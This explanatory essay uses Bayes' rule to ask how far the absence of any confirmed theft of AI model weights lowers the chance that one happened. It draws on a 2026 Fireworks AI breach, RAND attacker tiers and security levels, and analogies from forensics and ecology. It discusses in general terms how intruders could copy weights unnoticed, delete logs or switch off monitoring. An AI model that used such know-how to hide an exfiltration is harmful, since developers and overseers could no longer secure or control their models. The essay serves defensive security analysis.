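# What the absence of evidence says about whether AI model weights were stolen

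## What "no known theft" means, and the tools for weighing it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks with contributions from more than 100 experts, reports "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a full copy and suitable hardware can run the model. The leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which gives many people a reason to want a copy.

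The absence of any known theft is evidence that none has happened, though possibly weak evidence. Its strength depends on how likely a theft would have been to become known. How much worry should remain also depends on how likely theft was to begin with.

### Whether the statement still holds

A year later it appears to hold for frontier developers, the companies whose models match or exceed the most capable of their time. The closest case to an exception is Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Criminals got into its systems twice in October 2026. In the second intrusion, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the attackers compromised a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines, went through it into the company's development machines on 24 October, and ran their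 own workload there.

Fireworks published an updated notice on 9 November. The notice lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data that the intruders accessed, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also mentions model weights, but Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data".

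This is nearly a confirmed theft, but access doesn't prove that the intruders took a copy. None of these reports names the customers, so an outsider cannot tell whether a frontier developer was among them. Although the weights were unfinished, an unfinished model is a full set of numbers from an earlier point in training, and it may run well, only less capably than the final version. If the intruders copied such a set whole, they still stole a model.

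### Two filters between a theft and the public

The words "confirmed" and "publicly documented" each exclude some thefts. A theft is confirmed only if somebody notices it and then proves that it happened. Proving it can be hard even when investigators have the suspect model. According to *FALC* (2026), a paper on the forensics of AI systems, the main question in such an investigation is likely to be whether the model's makers stole it or trained it legitimately for a similar purpose.

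A theft that passes this first filter can still fail the second, because whoever confirmed it may tell nobody. The best hint of how often this happens is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. Many of the national security experts consulted for it said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is testimony from a small group (RAND interviewed 32 experts in all, six of them government security personnel), and it concerns state attacks in general, not attacks on AI companies. But it covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and any unnoticed ones would add to the number that never became public.

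Bengio and colleagues mention reports of other intrusions at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. Since some breaches do become public, the absence of reports of stolen weights is some evidence that none were stolen.

### What a thief takes, and what counts as theft

Model weights are files, which total terabytes for a frontier model, according to RAND. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so the developer's service runs as before. Any evidence of the theft has to come from access logs, network traffic, or what the thief later does with the copy.

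A thief can use stolen weights almost at once. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids that expense. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which an attacker might infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The developer also cannot undo the loss. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall every copy of weights that a company publishes on purpose, and this applies at least as well to a copy that a thief is hiding.

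Theft means that an unauthorised party obtains a usable copy of the weights. This includes cases where an insider with legitimate access passes them to someone without permission. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, likewise treats an insider who shares material this way as acting without authorisation. The techniques are a separate asset, and losing them is not a theft of weights.

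Copying a model's behaviour by querying it does not count as theft here either, though some sources use a broader definition. *FALC* describes the goal of model theft as a functionally identical copy of a proprietary model, by whatever route, and RAND's own study covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of the weights. The narrower meaning matters because copying by query has been publicly reported. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from three US agencies that six Chinese AI firms had run large distillation campaigns against American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which produces an imitation without giving the firm the original's weights. Counting it as theft would make "no known theft" false without helping to answer whether any weights were stolen.

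Leaks are harder to classify. RAND wrote in 2024 that there was already at least one known case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. It cites press coverage of a Meta language model that had turned up online by March 2023, and of a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues mention closed weights getting out through "theft or leakage", but their statement covers only theft. Under the definition above the distinction is shaky, since people without permission did end up with working copies. These leaks were public, though, and when anyone can download a model, its loss is obvious. The absence of evidence therefore bears only on thefts where the thief keeps the copy private.

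### Stating the hypothesis

"Have the weights been stolen?" is too vague a question to put a probability on unless we specify the model, the developer, the date and the kind of copy. For example, we could ask whether, by 5 December 2026, an unauthorised party had obtained a complete, usable copy of the final weights of a particular model from a particular developer.

The probability of theft depends on what the question covers, including whether it is about one developer or any of several. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten developers has a 5% chance of having had a model stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real thefts would not be independent, because an attacker who can get into one company can probably get into similar ones. If each developer's chance stays at 5%, this correlation lowers the chance of at least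 one theft. Two people can therefore agree on every fact, yet one can say that theft has probably not happened, meaning at a particular developer, while the other says that it may well have happened, meaning at any of the ten.

The date matters because the probability that a theft has occurred by a given day can only grow as the day moves later, unless new evidence lowers it. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, includes a time limit in its definitions for this kind of reason. It rates a developer's security by whether it would have a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal the developer's weights in under two months.

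The copy must be complete to count. The layers of a neural network feed into one another, so a thief who gets only part of the files may have nothing that runs. A complete copy at reduced numerical precision also counts, because it usually runs.

### Public silence and internal silence

Silence about theft can mean two things. Public silence means that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft. Internal silence means that the developer has found no theft and nobody has told it of one. A newspaper reader can observe only public silence. The developer's security team can observe internal silence, which is better evidence because only the first filter affects it.

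A company can detect a break-in well before it tells the customers affected. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on 24 October, by 杨's account, and Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) dates the notice to customers to Monday 9 November. For sixteen days the company knew of a break-in that its customers apparently did not. The customers owned the weights, but the absence of any internal report of theft was only as reliable as Fireworks's monitoring and its readiness to tell them. The same holds for any developer whose weights are stored on someone else's machines.

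An outsider can ask a company whether its security team has seen evidence of theft. A company that says it has none is claiming to report what that team has seen, but how reliable that statement is remains a separate question.

### Who might be stealing

Whether a theft is discovered depends heavily on the thief. RAND sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce these tiers in a later study. The figures for each tier are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

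| Tier | Typical operation | People | Duration | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | 100 | A year | $10 million |
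| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The tiers describe operations, not the organisations that run them. The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. Insiders don't fit the table well, because a disgruntled researcher has nothing close to ten collaborators and a million dollars but already has access. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about the same investment as defending against a crime syndicate.

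How much weight the absence of evidence deserves depends on the attacker's capabilities, which could range from those of one person with $1,000 and a free week to those of a thousand specialists protected by a state. Evidence that would almost certainly have exposed the lone attacker may be nearly useless for detecting the state-protected team.

### Bayes' rule, with a dog

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move a probability. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

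posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior probability, π, is the probability of theft as judged before taking the silence into account, and the prior odds are π/(1 − π). The posterior odds express the probability after taking the silence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if theft happened, divided by its probability if theft did not happen.

Suppose a stranger comes into a garden on 10% of nights, and the dog there barks at nine strangers in ten and at nothing else. Last night the dog was quiet. The probability of a quiet night is 0.1 if a stranger came and 1 if none did, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. The odds that a stranger came therefore fall from 1:9 to 1:90, and the probability from 10% to about 1%.

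A lazier dog might bark at only one stranger in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, so the odds move from 1:9 to 1:10 and the probability falls only from 10% to about 9%. Both owners heard no barking, but the lazy dog's silence is much weaker evidence that no stranger came. Counting nights gives the same result. Out of 1,000 nights, 100 have a stranger. The good dog stays quiet on 10 of those and on all 900 of the others, so 10 of its 910 quiet nights had a stranger, or about 1%. For the lazy dog, 90 of 990 quiet nights had a stranger, or about 9%.

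The public is like a neighbour who is out of earshot of the good dog. Suppose the owner mentions only half of its barks. The neighbour then hears nothing about 55 of the 100 nights with a stranger. After a night without news, the probability that a stranger came is about 6% for the neighbour, against 1% for the owner after a night without barking. The dog is as reliable as before, but the neighbour learns less because the owner doesn't report every bark.

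The assumption that the dog never barks at nothing also matters, though less. If the good dog barked on one in five nights without a stranger, a quiet night would be slightly less reassuring, and the owner's figure would be 1.4% instead of 1.1%. The assumption is fairly safe for stolen weights, because only a confirmed theft ends public silence, not a rumour or a hacker's boast, and false confirmations should be very rare. Silence is therefore close to certain if no theft happened, and the likelihood ratio is roughly the chance of silence after a real theft. That chance depends on how likely the developer is to notice the theft, how likely the thief is to reveal it and, for the public, how likely someone who knows is to disclose it.

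## How much silence lowers the probability of theft

The likelihood ratio of silence is the chance of silence after a theft divided by the chance of silence without one. The first is the miss probability, m. The second is 1 − f, where f is the chance that someone publicly confirms a theft that never happened.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of theft is 30%, and picture 1,000 developers in the same position. Thieves have taken the weights of 300 of them, and 300 × m of those thefts stay silent. The other 700 developers have lost nothing, and 700 × (1 − f) of them are silent too. Someone who knows only that a developer is among the silent ones should put the odds of theft at 300m to 700(1 − f). A different prior changes the counts but not the pattern:

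posterior odds = π/(1 − π) × m/(1 − f)

A small f hardly matters. With m at 0.72, for example, raising f from zero to 1% moves the posterior from 23.6% to 23.8%. With f at zero, the formula gives the probability directly:

posterior probability = πm / (1 − π + πm)

### What goes into m

A theft can come to light because the developer detects it, with probability d, or because the thief's own conduct exposes it, with probability r. The developer's security team hears nothing only if both of these fail. If they are independent, the miss probability for internal silence is

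m = (1 − d)(1 − r)

If q is the chance that a detected theft becomes public, a theft reaches the public through the developer with probability dq, and the miss probability for public silence is

m = (1 − dq)(1 − r)

The true figure for the public may be higher still, because r can differ between the two audiences. For example, a thief who sends a private ransom demand reveals the theft only to the developer.

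Learning of a theft through detection and disclosure takes two steps, and processes with more steps fail more often. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019), a study of how archaeologists reason from missing finds, cites the historian Henige on what has to happen for us to learn of a past event. Someone has to witness it and record it, the record has to survive, and someone has to find it and understand it. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), we would learn of only about one event in three. The detection probability d also depends on several steps inside the company. The logs have to capture the copying, the company has to keep them long enough, and somebody has to read them and recognise what they show.

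Multiplying (1 − d) by (1 − r) assumes that a thief who has escaped detection is as likely as any other to reveal the theft later. This is doubtful because a thief who is careful during the theft is probably careful afterwards. The exact probability of internal silence is (1 − d) times the chance of no exposure given no detection, which is larger than 1 − r for careful thieves.

Dependence between the two channels matters more when both are strong. With d = 0.2 and r = 0.1, independence gives m = 0.72, and m cannot exceed 0.8 because the developer catches a fifth of thefts. With d = 0.9 and r = 0.5, independence gives m = 0.05, but m could be as high as 0.1 if thieves expose only thefts that the developer also detects. The remaining odds of theft would then be twice as high as under independence. Dependence could also lower m below the independent figure, if thieves later advertise most of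 the thefts that the developer misses.

A related mistake is to count the same channel twice. If a developer would learn of a theft only because the thief offered the model for sale, that chance belongs in r. Including it in d as well makes silence look more reassuring than it is.

### The same silence at two developers

In this example, with illustrative figures throughout, two developers each have a 30% prior probability of theft and have found nothing so far. The first is lax. It has a 20% chance of detecting a theft, and the thieves it faces have a 10% chance of exposing themselves, so its miss probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43, by 0.72 gives 0.31, so the probability of theft falls from 30% to about 24%. In the count of 1,000 developers, 216 of the 300 thefts would have left no sign.

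If a vigilant developer detects 90% of thefts and the thieves reveal half of the rest, the probability that a theft goes unreported (the miss probability) is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Among 1,000 such developers, 300 of which had their weights stolen, 15 would have an unreported theft. The 700 developers with no theft would also have nothing to report, so when a developer reports no theft, the probability that one occurred falls from 30% to 15/715, or about 2%.

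Suppose that only half of detected thefts become public. A newspaper reader should then put the probability of theft at the lax developer at about 26%, barely higher than the 24% its own team should hold. At the vigilant developer, the reader's figure should be about 11%, five times the team's. Secrecy keeps the most information from the public at companies with good detection, because they detect a larger share of thefts and so have more to disclose.

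The table gives the posterior probability for other combinations, with f set to zero.

| Prior π | m = 0.9 | m = 0.7 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 28% | 23% | 18% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 41% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 70% | 68% | 62% | 54% | 32% | 10% |

When the prior is small, the posterior is close to π times m, so if a theft had an even chance of surfacing, silence cuts its probability by about half. When the prior is large, silence lowers the probability proportionally less. At a prior of 70%, with the same even chance of surfacing, theft is still more likely than not.

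Silence also can't settle a disagreement about the prior. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, and someone who starts at 50% has even odds, which are nine times as high. Silence multiplies both by the same m, so one person's odds are still nine times the other's. A reasonable prior therefore has to be justified on other grounds.

Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the m needed to reach a given posterior. Going from 30% to 3% requires an m of (3/97) ÷ (30/70), or about 0.07, so a theft must have had about a 93% chance of surfacing. Even halving the 30% requires a 59% chance. This is a useful check for anyone who first thought theft fairly likely and now treats it as negligible because nothing has come out.

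The public may be unable to reach the 93%. With r = 0.1 and q = 0.5, m would still be 0.45 even if the developer detected every theft, and public silence would lower a 30% probability of theft only to 16%. Lowering it further would require more disclosure or thieves who make more mistakes.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

All of this contradicts the familiar saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the saying to an 1895 dispute about boulders. Henry Howorth doubted that a glacier had carried certain foreign rocks to England, because he could find no terminal moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its furthest point. He suggested instead that Danish pirates had brought the rocks as anchors. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied that a missing moraine would not rule out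 an ice sheet, and credited the saying to a colleague, Dugald Bell.

Two years later Bell broke his own rule by arguing that the sea had never covered the land where some of these boulders lay, because it would have left traces all over the country and almost none had turned up. Sheppard and Bell could both be right, because m is high for an ice sheet, which might well leave no moraine that anyone can find. It is low for a sea, since it would be very surprising if one left almost no trace anywhere.

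*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows when the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false. Stephens uses "absence of evidence" to mean that someone looked for evidence and didn't find it. This must lower the probability of a hypothesis if three conditions hold: the person is not already certain of the hypothesis, the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the person has taken everything else they know into account.

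The condition about background knowledge matters most for stolen weights. Stephens imagines looking for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Normally, a lack of tracks is evidence that no bear came. But if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, there will be none either way, so their absence is not evidence. An intruder who can delete access logs is like that friend. If the developer knows that the intruder could have deleted them, clean logs should reassure it much less.

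Stephens also considers people who never look for evidence. Someone who stays indoors won't see tracks whether or not a bear has visited. Similarly, a developer that keeps no access logs has almost no chance of detecting a theft, so its silence lowers the probability of theft only to the extent that a thief would have been likely to expose the theft themselves.

He concedes that his argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. The size is m/(1 − f), the same kind of ratio that forensic scientists use. *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) describes a Mr Smith, accused of attacking a Ms Johnson, who spat on her attacker several times. Police arrest Smith twenty minutes later in the same T-shirt, and the laboratory finds only his own DNA on it. The likelihood ratio is the chance that her spitting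 would have left no recoverable DNA, which corresponds to m. If he had changed his T-shirt, the ratio would be 1 and the result would not be evidence either way.

In another version, both sides agree that the attacker spat on Ms Johnson but dispute whether the attacker was Mr Smith. The laboratory again finds no foreign DNA, this time on her T-shirt. Mr Smith and an unknown attacker were presumably equally likely to leave no DNA, so the result supports neither side. Taroni and colleagues conclude that absence of evidence has "no fixed evidential value", because its value depends on which hypotheses are being compared. Silence about stolen weights can likewise be evidence against theft without helping to decide which of two equally careful thieves would have done it.

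They also separate negative evidence, where an examiner looked and found nothing, from missing evidence, where nobody reported a result and perhaps nobody looked. A newspaper reader usually can't tell which kind a developer's silence is. The reader can still average over the possibilities. If there is a 50% chance that the developer runs searches at all, and such searches would catch 80% of thefts, the figure to use for d is 40%. (Both numbers are invented.)

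The saying is nearly true when the evidence was unlikely to appear even after a theft. As the chance that a theft surfaces approaches zero, m approaches 1 and silence changes the probability less and less, however decisive the evidence would have been. Suppose that a theft has a 1% chance of surfacing, and that a public confirmation is 1,000 times as likely after a theft as without one. A confirmation would raise a prior of 30% to 99.8%, while silence would lower it to 29.8%. Brewer reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's explanation that the saying survives because it seems harmless to say that something makes no difference when it makes a very small one.

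At the other extreme, Downey estimates in *Absence of Evidence* that if there were unicorns, there is a 99% chance people would have found them, because they have explored most of the world's land. Not having found any is evidence against unicorns at 100 to 1.

Archaeology has real cases that are nearly as strong. In the early 1930s, Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, the site that scholars generally identified with the biblical city of Ai, and reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. According to Wallach, this convinced many scholars that the events the Bible describes there had not happened. People who live in a town leave a lot of durable rubbish behind, so a town without any is very unlikely. Stealing weights is much less certain to leave evidence, because whether the copying leaves any trace depends on what the developer chose to record.

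### Searching more than once

A developer that searches its records again, and again finds nothing, should usually be more confident than before. Ecologists have a formula for this, because they often need to know whether an animal is really absent from a site or has only escaped notice. Wintle, Walshe and colleagues, in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, give the probability that a species is present after n surveys have failed to find it:

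π(1 − p)ⁿ / [1 − π + π(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here π is the prior probability that the species lives at the site, and p is the chance that a single survey finds it if the species is there. This is the formula for silence with m = (1 − p)ⁿ.

In their example, each survey has a 50% chance of finding the species if it is present, so six surveys would all miss it with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The chance that the species is there after six failed surveys also depends on how common it is at such sites. If it lives at one in four of them, the chance is about 0.5%. If it lives at three in four, the chance is almost 5%. Taking the 1.6% as the chance that the species is there confuses the chance of silence given presence with the chance of presence given silence, an error known as the inverse fallacy. People make the same error about theft when they argue that a developer that would catch 90% of thefts, and has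 caught none, has a 10% chance of having suffered one.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of searches needed for a chosen level of confidence. Wintle and colleagues did this for a tree frog that breeds in streams in eastern Australia. Night searches found the frog about 56% of the time where it was present, and automatic sound recorders found it 35% of the time. At the largest streams with palms, which suit the frog best, it took about nine failed searches or eighteen failed recordings to be 95% sure the frog was absent. Poorer habitat needed fewer because the frog was less likely to be there. By the same logic, a developer whose models many people want to steal has to search harder than an obscure one to be equally confident that no theft occurred.

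Suppose that each review of a developer's logs has a 30% chance of revealing a theft. By the formula, eight reviews that found nothing would lower the prior probability of theft from 30% to 2.4%. That holds only if each review has a 30% chance of revealing a theft that all the earlier ones missed. Wintle and colleagues warn that their formula for the number of searches fails when detections depend on one another, and reviews of the same logs are heavily dependent.

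Suppose 40% of thefts take a route that the logs don't record, and a review catches half of the rest. A single review still has a 30% chance of detecting a theft, as before. But the probability that eight reviews all miss a theft is now 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5⁸, or just over 0.40, so if they find nothing, the probability of theft is about 15% instead of 2.4%. A hundred more reviews would leave it at about 15%, because none of them can find a theft that the logs didn't record.

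*Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, which reports a search for a fungus in wild North American amphibians, accounts for two reasons why a test might miss the fungus at an affected site. The sampled animal may not carry it, or the test may fail on an animal that does. Sampling another animal gives a new chance to avoid both problems. Rereading the same logs is more like retesting the same animal. The developer would learn more from a different kind of check, such as having a separate team examine network traffic. If that check has an independent 30% chance of catching thefts that the logs missed, a single examination that finds nothing lowers the probability of theft from 15% to about 11%, which no number of further log reviews could do.

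### When silence would be a bad sign

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat silence as a sign of guilt. In February 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general Earl Warren told a congressional committee that residents of Japanese descent were a danger to the state. Nobody had reported any sabotage there, and Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" (*Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*). He reasoned that saboteurs were waiting for a set date, because scattered attacks beforehand would have alerted the authorities. The committee's chairman agreed that they would be fools to reveal themselves early.

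Warren interpreted a second silence the same way. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about subversive activities or disloyalty. They said none had, which he found "almost unbelievable". He did not consider that there might have been nothing to report, and the government went on to intern Japanese Americans.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, from Read the Sequences, gives the Bayesian reply. A patient group of saboteurs might well commit no sabotage for months, but sabotage is even less likely if no such group exists, so a lack of sabotage must make the group less probable. The essay also explains that a prior is a weighted average of the probabilities one would hold after each possible observation. Warren would surely have taken sabotage as evidence of a conspiracy, so he could not consistently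 take the lack of it as evidence of one too.

His reasoning is partly right, which may be why it persuades people. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance of no conspiracy, a 20% chance of an impatient one that would have struck by now, and a 10% chance of a patient one. A quiet few months rule out the impatient conspiracy, leaving the other two possibilities at odds of 70 to 10. The probability of a patient conspiracy has risen from 10% to 12.5%, but the probability of any conspiracy has fallen from 30% to 12.5%. Silence about model weights can likewise make a very stealthy theft slightly more probable while making theft as a whole less probable.

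Silence would raise the total probability of theft only if m were greater than 1 − f, meaning that silence was more likely after a theft than without one. Rare detection isn't enough. If a theft doesn't affect the rate of false confirmations, silence after a theft requires both that the real theft stay hidden and that no false confirmation occur, which can't be more likely than the absence of a false confirmation alone. The theft would have to prevent false confirmations that would otherwise have occurred. (The expressions for m built from d, r and q leave out the requirement that no false confirmation occur, so they are safe to use only when f is small.)

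Even then, silence can't raise the probability of theft enough to matter. Since m can't exceed 1, silence can multiply the odds of theft by at most 1/(1 − f). If the chance of a false public confirmation is 1%, silence could raise a 30% probability of theft to at most 30.2%.

Silence in a developer's security monitoring can be evidence of an intrusion. Monitoring often produces false alerts, so f here is the chance of a false alert rather than a false confirmation. Suppose ordinary activity sets off at least one alert in 60% of weeks, so that a week without alerts has a 40% chance if nobody has broken in. An intruder who has switched off the monitoring makes a quiet week almost certain, or about 2.5 times as likely. If the prior probability of such an intruder were 30%, one quiet week would raise it to about 52%. A security team therefore has reason to worry when alerts that are normally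 frequent stop. Warren's argument would have needed signs of sabotage to be similarly frequent in California even when nobody was planning any.

### Suspicions that silence cannot refute

A sceptic might object that the suspicion of a perfectly hidden theft is unfalsifiable, because no amount of silence is evidence against a theft that leaves no trace.

The premise about silence is correct. If a theft is certain to stay hidden, m is 1, and the likelihood ratio is also 1 as long as false confirmations are negligible. Silence then neither raises nor lowers the probability of theft from its prior. The suspicion is therefore only as strong as the case for that prior, which might rest on capable attackers and known weaknesses in the developer's security.

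Few thefts are certain to stay hidden, though, and m falls when people look harder. Suppose the lax developer raises its detection probability from 20% to 90% with tools that can also uncover past thefts, while the thieves' chance of exposing themselves stays at 10%. The miss probability drops from 0.72 to 0.09. The tools will probably find a theft if there was one, and if they find nothing, the probability of theft is under 4% instead of 24%. The suspicion of theft was therefore testable, but the developer's earlier monitoring tested it only weakly.

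Brewer makes a related point about geologists who disagree over when plate tectonics began. Some rocks, such as blueschist, appear to form only where one plate slides beneath another, and geologists have found none older than about a billion years. Robert Stern takes this as evidence that plates did not slide beneath one another before then. Others reply that erosion destroyed the older blueschist, or that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster. Brewer argues that treating the absence as evidence is worthwhile even when nobody could expect such old rocks to survive, because it pushes geologists to state and test assumptions like these.

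This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't make weak evidence any stronger. For stolen weights, it suggests that both sides should make claims investigators can check. Someone who dismisses the silence should be able to describe how terabytes of data could have left the company unnoticed, and someone who relies heavily on it should be able to name the monitoring that would have detected the transfer.

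A suspicion of theft becomes empty if its holder responds to every failed search by supposing a more skilled thief. Each added skill describes a rarer kind of theft, which must start from a lower prior. If only a tenth of the original 30% probability covers thefts that could evade the new monitoring, those thefts have a prior of 3%. Ruling out every other kind of theft would raise their probability to only about 4%.

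## How likely theft is before silence is counted

Silence multiplies the odds of theft by m, so calculating the updated odds requires a starting probability, π. This prior has to come from evidence about attackers and defences, specifically how often capable people try to take a developer's weights and how often they would succeed.

### Attempts, successes and time

Suppose attackers make λ serious attempts a year on a developer, each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the exposure lasts t years. The expected number of thefts is then λst. If attempts arrive at random around a steady average rate, the chance of no theft at all is exp(−λst), and the prior probability of at least one is

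π = 1 − exp(−λst)

For example, if a developer faces two attempts a year for two years, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the expected number of thefts is 0.4, and π is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33%. π is below 40% because some developers in this position would have their weights stolen more than once, and the formula counts each developer only once.

Twenty attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, would give the same 33%, because only the product of λ and s matters. "Serious attempt" can therefore be defined in any sensible way, as long as λ and s use the same definition. If λ includes every phishing email, s must be tiny. It would be a mistake to multiply the number of attacks a company blocks in a year by the success rate of a skilled team of intruders.

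The exposure time depends on the question. Two years might suit a question about any of a developer's recent models. For a single model finished six months ago, the same λ and s give a probability of theft of only about 10%.

The formula also assumes that we know s, and we don't. Suppose s is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which still averages 10%. The prior is then the average of 4% and 53%, or about 29% instead of 33%. It is lower because successful thefts are concentrated at the developers with weak security, so more of the other developers have no thefts.

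### Adding up the tiers

Using a single λ and s hides large differences between RAND's attacker tiers, which run from amateurs (OC1) to top-priority state operations (OC5). Expected thefts from separate tiers add up, so we can estimate λ and s for each tier, multiply them, and sum the results. The figures in this table are invented.

| Tier | Attempts a year | Chance each succeeds | Expected thefts in two years |
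|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.004 |
| OC2 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| OC3 | 2 | 3% | 0.12 |
| OC4 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.20 |
| OC5 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.06 |

The total is about 0.4, so π is again 33%. Amateurs and lone professionals make 92% of the attempts here but account for 6% of the expected thefts. Four times as many attempts by amateurs would raise π by less than one percentage point, while four times as many standard state operations (OC4) would raise it to 63%.

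States account for almost two thirds of the expected thefts in this example. That affects how strong the silence is as evidence, because m for the developer as a whole is an average over thefts, not attempts. If most successful thieves would be states, m should be close to its value for states.

### How often anyone tries

λ has the weakest evidence of the three inputs. What is public mostly concerns how many operations attackers could run, and says little about how many they aim at AI developers. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It also cites a remark by the FBI's director in 2023 implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

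Suppose a state runs 100 operations a year at OC4, as the most capable states can. Then λ from that state is 1 if it aims 1% of them at a particular developer, and 0.1 if it aims 0.1%. We can't tell from the capacity figures which share is closer to the truth, and over two years the choice changes π about as much as any other input.

The cost of an operation is also a poor guide to how likely theft is. States reuse the tools and infrastructure they build, so, as RAND points out, one more attack costs them far less than the first. A count of detected attacks "would systematically underestimate" how common advanced attacks are, because most of the well-resourced state attacks that RAND's experts knew of never became public.

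### How often an attempt would succeed

More evidence is available for s. For RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, experts scored how likely a single operation from each tier would be to carry out each of 38 attack methods. They gave top-priority state operations the highest score, a chance above 80%, on 20 methods, standard state operations on nine, and amateurs on none. They gave amateurs the lowest score, a chance of 20% or less, on 28.

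The experts imagined an average technology company with basic security and counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so these scores are not values of s. A thief usually needs several such steps in a row. If we take the middle of each score's range, a lone professional (OC2) has about a 70% chance of tricking an employee, a 50% chance of extending the access gained, and a 30% chance of exploiting a less secure copy of the data. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is about 10%, and the thief still has to get terabytes of data out.

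But an attacker can also try more than one route. If five independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, there would be a 41% chance that at least one works. The scores are good evidence that s rises steeply from tier to tier, but weak evidence of its value in any given tier.

The experts also disagreed most about the two state tiers, which matter most to the total, and their views on OC1 to OC3 were much closer. According to RAND, opinions on defences ranged from the belief that measures designed against criminals and insiders would stop everyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

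These scores date from 2024, and AI has since made hacking easier. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of the 42 who answered the section on cybersecurity, 92% judged that AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 57% expected AI to favour attackers in the near term. RAND's experts had given a lone professional a 20–40% chance of finding and exploiting a previously unreported flaw, which now looks low. Defenders have the same tools, though, and 81% of the 42 respondents thought AI was very likely to improve every kind of defence the survey listed.

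#### What is known about developers' security

RAND's security levels run from SL1 to SL5, based on the tier of attacker a system can probably stop. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force working towards SL5, put most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower, though she called this a personal estimate because no company publishes its level. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops.

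A month earlier, Dean had reached a similar view. He placed companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3. His main reason was the risk from insiders, since he assumed around 1,000 employees at the leading companies could interact with the weights in their daily work. Some of RAND's experts had insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number to the low tens, although others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

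The evidence from 2026 is less specific. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but those levels are not meant to stop insiders or states.

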